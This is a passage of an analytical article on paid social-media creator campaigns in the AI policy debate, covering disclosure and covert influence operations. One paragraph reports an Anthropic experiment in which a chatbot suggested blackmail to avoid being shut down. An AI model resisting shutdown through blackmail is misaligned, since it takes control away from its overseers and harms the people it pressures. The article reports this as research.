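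The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects since starting a digital media programme in 2025. Its application form gives a budget of $100,000 a month, which would buy 20 videos at the price SM4 offered. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, supported about a dozen creators on condition that 60 percent of their content during that time dealt with AI's effects on society.

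Requiring creators to cover a subject leaves them freer than giving them a script, since a fellow can choose to talk about jobs and ignore extinction. But it also means that most of a creator's posts for two months must be about that subject, which may make them less persuasive. In the experiment by Chmel and colleagues, creators who brought politics into a fifth of their videos had about as much effect as those who talked about little else.

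Hank Green, who runs SciShow, took ControlAI's money although he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. He says he wants his viewers to hear a range of views. That is a respectable reason, but a label still matters, because without one viewers could have mistaken the sponsor's level of alarm for his.

The safety groups are more open than Build American AI in one way, since ControlAI discussed its payments with reporters and gave them viewing figures, and the Future of Life Institute advertises its funding. The article does not describe the labels on the videos, so it is unclear whether viewers could see who had paid. If any video lacked a sponsor's name, the groups would deserve the same criticism as Build American AI.

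#### Whether the warnings are misinformation

Leading the Future's charge about false claims has less support. The Post wrote in April 2026 that most experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity as a whole. A forecast of catastrophe can be badly argued or premature, but nobody can check it yet, unlike a false statement about what a bill says. Some videos in this field are exaggerated. ControlAI paid for one called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", a title that presents a disputed possibility as an everyday hazard.

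Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience of creators how he had revived a video that flopped. The video covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The new title had some basis, but many people who saw it must have imagined something other than a laboratory test. The article does not say that any group paid for the video, so it is evidence about the genre rather than sponsors.

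Critics of Leading the Future have also made mistakes. For example, the Tech Oversight Project called labelled posts "undisclosed". None of this amounts to a misinformation campaign. Build American AI's own script is at least as misleading as ControlAI's title, because it includes the unsupported claim that China would obtain children's data by winning the race.

Two other efforts are easy to mistake for campaigns paid for by safety groups. One is *#TeamHuman*, a petition by Team Human for a global slowdown in AI, led by creators who claim more than 300 million subscribers in total. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, is named on the petition's page and will deliver the signatures. Creators' support for the petition is not evidence that they were paid.

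The other campaign paid ordinary people to call for tighter AI regulation. *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content* (Bensinger and Thompson, 2026) mentions it briefly. The payer may not have been an AI safety group, since unions, parents' organisations and artists also want regulation. The article's main example, a progressive group's campaign about the cost of living, shows how cheap this method can be. The group paid at most $30 a post to more than 100 people, including a man who pretended to be struggling near Dallas. One of his videos had nearly 3 million views, which works out to about a cent per thousand. An SM4 video at $5,000 would have needed 500 million views to match that rate.

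### TikTok in 2022 and Chorus in 2025

The closest precedent for the message about China was a campaign to turn the public against TikTok, which did not use creators. The Washington Post reported in March 2022 that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had hired Targeted Victory to run it. Zac Moffatt, now one of Leading the Future's two leaders, co-founded and ran the firm. Internal emails showed its staff placing opinion columns and letters in local newspapers and spreading stories about dangerous TikTok crazes, some of which had started on Facebook. The published pieces did not mention Meta's role.

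In one of the letters, published in The Denver Post, a new parent wrote that many people suspected China of gathering data on children. The 2026 script combined the same elements: a parent, a Chinese threat, children's data and background funding from an American company, although the 2022 argument concerned a Chinese app that children used.

Moffatt's firm had already promoted this argument for a client, so the network's leadership did not need an outside agency to suggest it. This does not show that Moffatt helped write the script, since he runs the super PAC and the brief came from the nonprofit. Meta defended the campaign by saying that TikTok deserved scrutiny in proportion to its success. Taylor Lorenz co-wrote that report too.

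Chorus is a precedent for paying creators in this way. In August 2025 Lorenz reported in WIRED that the programme was offering Democratic-leaning creators up to $8,000 a month, with money from the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a large liberal 501(c)(4). The contracts restricted what creators could say publicly about the arrangement. Chorus's defenders replied that it trained and supported people who already held these views and did not dictate their posts.

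Even if Chorus's defenders are right, a monthly payment creates a problem that a fee per video does not. No single post is the advertisement, so there is no obvious place to put a label, and followers can learn about the money only if the creator tells them. Chorus's disclosure was worse than in the first phase of Build American AI's campaign, whose creators at least wrote "ad" and are not known to have promised secrecy. But if its defenders are right, Chorus had less control over what creators said than Build American AI's campaign did, since SM4 gave that campaign's creators sample lines.

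### Covert accounts with invented owners

All these campaigns used real people, mostly posting under names their followers knew, but some groups use fake accounts instead. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two sets of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned because they probably belonged to covert operations in China. Staff at a private Chinese company that worked for provincial governments apparently ran the first set. They wrote their prompts in Chinese, posed as Americans and asked for English comments and comic strips blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. X accounts that appeared to be fake then posted the results beside links to real news stories.

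The second set attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Its operators asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping. OpenAI linked this set to other X accounts whose owners falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data.

One of the Chinese operators' work reports recommended building "real, trustworthy and daily life personas" on Facebook, partly through lifestyle content. Build American AI wanted the same kind of trust when it hired people with family accounts, but they had already earned it, while the Chinese operators had to invent personas and failed to win it. Most of the operators' posts got little or no response, and OpenAI put the operation in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far such campaigns spread.

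OpenAI has a stake in the debate because it needs data centers and its president helps fund Build American AI's network. Even so, its findings offer little support for dismissing opposition to data centers as Chinese propaganda. OpenAI reported that the operators used concerns Americans already had, and it found no sign that the operators had shifted opinion.

Fake accounts have also supported the industry. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* identifies more than 400 that began taking Nvidia's side on chip exports in November 2025, and traces them to an Israeli influence operation that says it has closed. The accounts, whose supposed owners included day traders and a nurse's aide, replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, an advocate of export controls. Some also supported a militia in Sudan's civil war, which suggests the operation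 had several clients. Nvidia said it had recently learned of the accounts and had been unable to find out who was behind them.
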